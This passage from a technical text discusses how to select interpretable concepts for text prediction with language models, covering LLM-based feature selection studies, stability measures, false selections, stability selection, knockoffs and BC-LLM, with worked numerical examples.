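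A language model can also choose concepts directly from the pool, without concept scores. *LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024) popularized this approach. It gave language models table column names and a task description, and reported that the best models, without seeing any data, chose about as well as lasso.

Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) also study tabular data in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, but reach a less favorable conclusion. Their language models are given each column's name and summary statistics, but no rows of data and no information about how the column relates to the target. The comparison includes lasso, the importance scores of a boosted-tree model, and mRMR, which favors columns that are related to the target but not to each other. A boosted-tree model then makes predictions from the chosen columns on three classification and three regression datasets.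 The last three rows of results repeat the statistical rules with about a third of the columns.

| Selector | Columns kept | AUC (classification) | $R^2$ (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| Lasso | 67% | 0.910 | 0.620 |
| Tree importance | 49% | 0.897 | 0.689 |
| mRMR | 49% | 0.889 | 0.692 |
| Prompted Llama, 70 billion parameters | 61% | 0.878 | 0.682 |
| Prompted Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 30% | 0.819 | 0.571 |
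| Lasso, shortened | 33% | 0.877 | 0.631 |
| Tree importance, shortened | 33% | 0.890 | 0.646 |
| mRMR, shortened | 33% | 0.872 | 0.663 |

The shortened versions are the fairer comparison for the smaller language model because they keep about as many columns as it does and use only training rows, whereas the longer versions also used the evaluation rows. All three shortened versions still clearly outperform it on both kinds of task. Training the smaller model by reinforcement learning to choose better columns raised its average $R^2$ to 0.596 but lowered its AUC to 0.799.

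The larger model does much better, but it keeps nearly twice as many columns as the shortened rules do, and the study doesn't test it at the shorter length. Both language models date from 2024, so current ones may choose better.

A second experiment shows how much the smaller model relies on column names. Memar and colleagues hid the names or assigned them to the wrong columns, keeping the number of selected columns the same. Hiding the names lowered the average $R^2$ from 0.556 to 0.359, but the AUC only from 0.775 to 0.759. On a dataset of house prices, wrong names lowered $R^2$ from 0.886 to 0.542. The model kept choosing some of the same names, although they now belonged to different columns, and selected none of the columns it had chosen before. The summary statistics stayed with their columns, but the model evidently didn't use them to detect the switch.

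For text concepts, the corresponding risk is choosing a phrase that sounds useful but has unreliable scores. A language model would probably choose "is sarcastic about the service" for predicting ratings, even if the scorer rarely recognizes sarcasm. It also has no way to measure how common a concept is in a particular dataset. If the same model wrote the pool, it already chose every concept in it for relevance, so asking it to select again may separate good candidates from bad ones less well than it does for table columns.

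Prompting may be more useful for shortening the pool before making the final choice with another rule. If a language model cuts 300 candidates to 60, scoring a sample of 1,000 texts takes 60,000 answers instead of 300,000, and forward selection or lasso can then test the 60 against the labels. The first cut can keep doubtful concepts, since they only add more scoring and a good concept removed at this stage can't be selected later.

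## Stability of the selection and false selections

Changing the sample of texts, the candidate pool or the scorer can change which ten concepts are selected. Sometimes this only swaps one paraphrase for another, but it can also expose a false selection, which is a concept selected by chance that is unrelated to the label.

### Overlap between selected sets

To measure stability, draw many resamples of the texts, run the selection rule on each, and compare the resulting sets two at a time. The usual comparison is the Jaccard index, the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

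$$J(S, T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}.$$

Two sets of ten that share five concepts have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. The stability of the rule is the average index over all pairs of resamples.

Large sets overlap by chance. Two random sets of 100 from a pool of 300 share about 33 concepts and have an index of 0.2. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) therefore also reports a consistency index. For two sets of size $k$ from a pool of $M$ that share $r$ concepts, it is

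$$\frac{rM - k^2}{k(M - k)},$$

which is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones.

Both measures treat a paraphrase as a different concept. If one sample gives "praises the food", "staff are attentive" and "good value", and another gives "calls a dish delicious" with the same last two, the Jaccard index is only 0.5. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, criticize this behavior and recommend a measure that treats highly similar features as exchangeable. A simple version pairs concepts one to one across the two sets when their similarity exceeds a threshold, and counts each pair as shared. The two restaurant sets then have an index of 1. Reporting both versions is useful because a low value on only the ordinary index shows that the selections differ in wording but not in subject matter.

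### How A and A′ trade places

Forward selection starts with A because its correlation with the rating is 0.60, against 0.58 for A′, but the order can easily reverse in a sample. If the scores are roughly normal, the difference between the two sample correlations has a standard error of about $0.36/\sqrt{n}$. With 200 reviews, the standard error is 0.025, more than the true difference of 0.02, and A′ has the higher correlation in about 21% of samples. With 1,000 reviews, this happens in about 4% of samples.

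When A′ enters first, the final set is A′, B and C, and $R^2$ is 0.624 instead of 0.646. An $R^2$ measured on 200 reviews has a standard error of about 0.04, so hardly anyone would notice from the accuracy that the explanation had changed.

When "praises the food" tops the list, the data support only the claim that liking the food goes with a high rating. They don't show that general praise drives the rating and that calling a particular dish delicious doesn't matter, since a fifth of samples would suggest the opposite. A concept's absence from the list means only that it was unnecessary once the others were included. One way to check whether a concept is essential is to delete it from the pool and select again. If a paraphrase takes its place and accuracy barely falls, the explanation should name the shared idea or list both phrases.

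High stability doesn't prove that a selection is good either. With enough reviews, the lasso with a budget of three nearly always picks A, A′ and B and leaves out "good value".

### The best of 300 useless concepts

Suppose a pool contains 300 concepts that have nothing to do with the rating, and someone scores them on 200 texts. By chance, each concept's correlation with the rating varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the concepts are independent, the largest of the 300 correlations, ignoring sign, stays below a value $t$ with probability

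$$\big(1 - P(|r| > t)\big)^{300}.$$

Setting this to one half gives $P(|r| > t) = 0.0023$, which corresponds to 3.05 standard deviations. The best useless concept therefore typically has a correlation of about 0.21. "Good value" has a true correlation of 0.30, but it would rank below the best useless concept in roughly one sample in eight.

Near-duplicates in the pool reduce the number of independent tries, but this helps little. With 100 independent concepts, the largest correlation is still about 0.19. Adding texts helps much more, and with 2,000 texts the largest correlation for 300 concepts falls to 0.07.

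The problem gets worse as more concepts are selected. Forward selection of ten concepts from the 300 useless ones would reach an $R^2$ of roughly 0.3 on the 200 texts. On new texts the $R^2$ would be negative, meaning that the model would do worse than always predicting the average rating. A minimum gain does little to prevent false selections unless it is adjusted for the size of the pool. In the restaurant example, a minimum of 0.01 stopped the procedure after A, B and C. If the pool also held 300 useless concepts and there were only 200 reviews, the best useless concept would typically add about 0.016 at that point, so the procedure would continue.

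### Held-out texts

The simplest remedy is to estimate accuracy on texts that played no part in the search.

1. Set aside some of the texts before asking a language model for concepts, so that none of them appear in its prompts.
2. Score the remaining texts on the whole pool, select the concepts, choose the budget and fit the weights.
3. Score the held-out texts on the chosen concepts only, and measure accuracy once.

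Cross-validation has to repeat the whole selection inside every fold. Selecting concepts on all the texts and cross-validating only the final weights leaves most of the optimistic bias, because the selection has already used the held-out texts.

Testing on held-out texts corrects the accuracy estimate but doesn't identify which of the ten concepts were selected by chance. A set with eight useful concepts and two useless ones can do well on new texts.

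### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, published in a journal in 2010, look for concepts that a rule chooses again and again. Their method works with the lasso, forward selection, matching pursuit and most other rules:

1. Draw a random half of the texts, without replacement.
2. Run the selection rule on that half and record which concepts it chooses.
3. Repeat about 100 times.
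4. Keep every concept that appears in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs, with $\pi$ usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Suppose the pool contains "good value" and the 300 useless concepts, and the rule takes the ten highest correlations in each half-sample of 100 texts. A concept then needs a correlation of about 0.22 to get in. The luckiest useless concept, with 0.21 on the full sample, gets in about half the time. "Good value", with 0.30 on the full sample, gets in about 90% of the time. A selection-frequency cutoff of 0.6 would usually separate the two, but a cutoff of 0.4 would not.

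Meinshausen and Bühlmann also bound the expected number of false selections, $E(V)$. If the rule chooses $q$ of $M$ concepts per run on average, then

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,M}.$$

With ten choices per run from a pool of 300, the bound is 1.67 false selections at a cutoff of 0.6 and 0.42 at 0.9. The bound assumes that the useless concepts are exchangeable and that the rule is no worse than random guessing, which is a mild condition. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that exchangeability essentially means every useless concept has the same chance of selection. A pool written by a language model probably violates this assumption, because a vague phrase such as "a great evening out" is much more likely to be chosen than "mentions a birthday", even when neither adds anything to the other concepts. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that the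 bound still held up well on real data.

One test of stability selection used measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of bacteria. The values for all but six genes were shuffled, which destroyed any link between the shuffled genes and the outcome. A lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, four of the six intact genes stood out clearly from the shuffled ones. All six did when each run also varied the penalty at random from gene to gene.

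The repeated runs use the same score matrix, so they need no more language model answers. For the lasso, 100 runs take about three to five times as much computation as ten-fold cross-validation. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) uses complementary pairs of halves, with each text in exactly one half of each pair, and shows that the bound then holds for any number of pairs, even one.

### Paraphrases that split the vote

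Stability selection works badly when several phrases express the same fact. With 200 restaurant reviews and a budget of two phrases, forward selection on halves of the data (100 reviews each) would choose A about 71% of the time and A′ about 29%. A cutoff of 0.75 would exclude both, even though nearly every run would include one of them.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove a version of this for the lasso. When an important variable has two equally good and nearly identical stand-ins, the lasso tends to pick one of them, with equal probability, and leave the other until later. They also simulated 200 observations with ten stand-ins (each correlated at 0.9 with the important variable), ten weaker variables and 80 useless ones. Any one stand-in would have predicted the outcome better than any weaker variable, but many of the weaker variables got more votes. For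 most model sizes, stability selection predicted worse than the lasso alone.

To fix this, they first group similar features, then count the runs that choose at least one member of each group. Close to 100% of runs would then count as choosing the group containing A and A′. Faletto and Bien replace each important group with a weighted average of its members, with weights that can depend on how often the runs chose each one. When the features are concepts, an average of several phrases needs a new name. Using only the most frequently chosen phrase is easier to read but somewhat less accurate, because averaging cancels part of the noise in the individual scores.

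### Knockoffs

The knockoff method compares each concept with an artificial copy, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the originals do, and each knockoff has the same correlations with the other originals as the concept it copies. Because the knockoffs are generated without using the label, they provide no information about it beyond what the real concepts provide.

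*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies the method to text. The features come from a sparse autoencoder on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the label is whether a sentence from a film review is positive.

1. From 32,768 features, keep the 512 with the highest average activity on 4,096 sentences.
2. Generate a knockoff for each of the 512.
3. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to all 1,024 columns.
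4. For each feature, subtract the absolute weight of the knockoff from that of the original. Call the difference $W_j$.
5. Select the features with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max\big(1,\, \#\{j : W_j \ge t\}\big)} \le q.$$

For a useless feature, the original and the knockoff are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones come from useless features. Under the method's assumptions, this keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of selections that are false, at or below $q$.

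With $q = 0.1$, Enkhbayar selected 129 of the 512 features at a threshold of 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 features had a value of −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee depends on generating the knockoffs from the correct distribution. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, but autoencoder features are zero on many sentences (one of the top ten was active on only 5%), so the 10% is approximate. It is also an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so the share of false selections among these 129 could be higher. The study used a single random seed, and new knockoffs could give a different selection. The only accuracy reported, 77.4%, was measured on the training data.

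Some of Enkhbayar's conclusions are stronger than the method supports. Enkhbayar says that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal, but a feature can miss the threshold because its effect is too weak to detect. Enkhbayar also describes features with strongly negative values as misleading, although chance alone produces such values. The selected features' average $W_j$ is 5.4 times the average size of $W_j$ for the rejected ones, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because the features were selected by $W_j$.

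Knockoffs have two limitations for choosing a short list of concepts. The numerator in the formula is at least 1, so with $q = 0.1$ the method selects either no concepts or at least ten. Near-duplicates also make it much less sensitive. A concept counts as useless if it adds nothing to the others combined, which is true of every exact paraphrase. In Enkhbayar's construction, if any two concepts nearly coincide, every knockoff must also be closer to its original. The correlation matrix of the restaurant concepts has a smallest eigenvalue of 0.1, so every knockoff would have a correlation of 0.8 with its original, even the knockoff of "good value", which has no near-duplicate. Anyone using knockoffs on a generated pool should remove or group paraphrases first.

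### A distribution over concept sets

BC-LLM, the method of Feng and colleagues, keeps many concept sets instead of one. It starts with $K$ concepts that a language model proposes, then tries to replace them one at a time:

1. Drop one concept and split the texts into random halves.
2. Summarize which key phrases in the first half help to predict the label beyond the remaining concepts, and have a language model propose replacements.
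3. Have the language model score the texts on the replacements.
4. Accept a replacement with a probability that depends on the labels in the second half.

If $\mathbf{y}_1$ and $\mathbf{y}_2$ are the labels in the two halves, the acceptance probability for a single proposal is

$$\min\left\{\frac{p(\mathbf{y}_2 \mid \mathbf{y}_1, \text{new set})}{p(\mathbf{y}_2 \mid \mathbf{y}_1, \text{old set})},\; 1\right\}.$$

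A new set always replaces the old one if it makes the second half's labels more probable, and replaces it half the time if it makes them half as probable. Two equally good paraphrases will therefore both appear among the sets the method visits, and the share of those sets containing each one is a measure of uncertainty. A new set that fits the first half only by chance will usually fail on the second.

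Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method converges to the best set even if the language model supplies a poor prior. The proof assumes that there is a single best set, that the language model keeps proposing the concepts in that set, and that no concept is nearly a linear combination of others. Exact paraphrases violate the first assumption because they produce several equally good sets.

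To test whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts, researchers simulated an outcome from five facts in real clinical notes: whether the patient drinks, smokes, uses drugs, is unemployed or is retired. They compared BC-LLM with a one-shot method, in which the language model proposes concepts once, and a greedy method ("boosting"), which adds concepts to fix errors but never revises earlier ones. BC-LLM predicted better than both and recovered more of the five facts. With 400 notes, it predicted as well as a model given the true concepts. It did not settle on one of the many versions of the smoking concept, which is appropriate because their scores were nearly identical.

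The results on a real outcome are less clear. Feng and colleagues used notes on 1,000 heart-failure patients to improve a hospital's prediction of readmission, and tested on 500 others.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's existing model | 0.60 | not given |
| One-shot concepts | 0.59 | 0.52–0.65 |
| Greedy concepts | 0.59 | 0.52–0.66 |
| BC-LLM | 0.64 | 0.58–0.70 |

The intervals overlap a lot, so BC-LLM's lead could be due to chance. Four clinicians rated the relevance of the concepts without knowing which method had produced each one. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5 out of 3, and the other methods' concepts averaged at most 2.1.

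Keeping a distribution also makes the explanation longer. Each readmission set has four concepts, but the published summary lists ten, from "history of drug use" in 76% of the sets to "substance dependence" in 6%. These shares are rough because the method keeps only about 20 sets and each differs from the previous one by at most one concept.

BC-LLM uses fewer queries than scoring a large pool one question at a time, partly because it groups its questions, which other selection rules could also do. With five concepts, five rounds and ten proposals per replacement, it scores up to 250 candidates on every text, more than the 208 in the film-review pool of Sun and colleagues. It needs only about 25 queries per text because each query covers ten candidates.

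### A new pool

Resampling the texts doesn't show what would happen if the language model wrote the pool again. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* tests this for CIFAR-100 by generating five vocabularies with the same model and prompts. The average Jaccard index over the ten pairs of vocabularies is 0.48 when paraphrases with a cosine similarity above 0.75 count as matches.

For two vocabularies of equal size, an index of 0.48 means that about 65% of the concepts in one have a match in the other. If selected concepts matched at the same rate and independently of each other, all ten concepts on a list would have a match in a second pool only about 1% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because obvious and useful concepts are more likely to come up again. But the 0.75 threshold for a match is looser than the 0.9 that the same study uses to remove duplicates, so some matches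 may not be true paraphrases. The result is from images, and pools for text may overlap more or less.

A practical response is to generate several pools, merge them, and then remove duplicates. The merged pool is less likely to miss an important concept, but its larger size also makes it more likely that an irrelevant concept will be selected by chance.

Changing the language model can even reverse a comparison between methods. Feng and colleagues repeated their test on bird photographs with a second model, which both proposed and scored the concepts.

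| Method (images) | Accuracy with GPT-4o mini | Accuracy with Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot concepts | 64.0% | 58.3% |
| Greedy concepts | 53.8% | 64.0% |
| BC-LLM | 68.0% | 66.5% |

The one-shot method leads the greedy one by ten points with the first model and trails it by six with the second. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so part of these differences may be noise.

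### Errors in the scores

Scoring errors that have nothing to do with the label make a concept look less useful than it is. If the measured scores have a correlation of $c$ with the true ones, the concept's correlation with the rating shrinks by the same factor $c$. For a yes/no concept that is true of a share $p$ of the texts, and a scorer that gives the wrong answer at a rate $e$,

$$c = (1 - 2e)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m(1-m)}}, \qquad m = p + e - 2pe,$$

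where $m$ is the share of texts that get a "yes". With an error rate of 10%, a concept that is true of half the texts keeps 80% of its correlation, while one that is true of 5% keeps only 50%. Most of the rare concept's "yes" answers are then mistakes.

This tilts selection toward concepts that are easy to score. Scoring "calls a dish delicious" (A′) takes little more than a search for certain words, while scoring "praises the food" (A) takes judgment. If the scorer is perfect on A′ but $c$ is 0.8 for A, A's correlation with the rating falls from 0.60 to 0.48, well below the 0.58 of A′. Forward selection then chooses A′, the narrower phrase, in almost any sample.

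Scoring errors can also make a near-duplicate look necessary. If someone puts A on the list anyway, forward selection adds B and then A′. The gain from A′ after A and B has risen from 0.007 to 0.096, which exceeds the 0.090 for "good value". A′ now supplies information about the food that is missing from A's scores, so food appears on the list twice because of a measurement problem.

Which concepts are scored least accurately depends on the scorer. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compares two scorers on 236 pairs of phrases about photographs. In each pair, one phrase is true and the other has the same objects but a different action, such as a dog jumping to catch a frisbee and a dog resting beside one. OWLv2, an object detector, ranked the true phrase higher in 54% of pairs, hardly better than guessing, while GPT-4o did so in 83%. GPT-4o had also helped to write the phrases, which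 may have favored it. With the detector as the scorer, concepts about actions would look nearly useless, and a selection rule would choose mostly objects.

Errors related to the label instead raise a concept's correlation with it. For example, a language model may mark "staff are attentive" as true for an enthusiastic review that never mentions the staff. The score then correlates more strongly with the rating because it partly measures the reviewer's general mood, which is a form of leakage. A rule that uses the labels will select such a concept over one with accurate scores.

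Scoring a sample of texts twice shows how large the random errors are. If the two sets of scores have independent errors of the same size, their correlation is $c^2$. For A it would be 0.64, and dividing the measured 0.48 by $\sqrt{0.64}$ recovers the true 0.60. The second set should come from people or a different model, because a model that repeats its own mistakes will seem more reliable than it is. The corrected value is a reason to reword the question and score A again before leaving it out, but not to select A as it stands, since the predictor has to work with the noisy scores.
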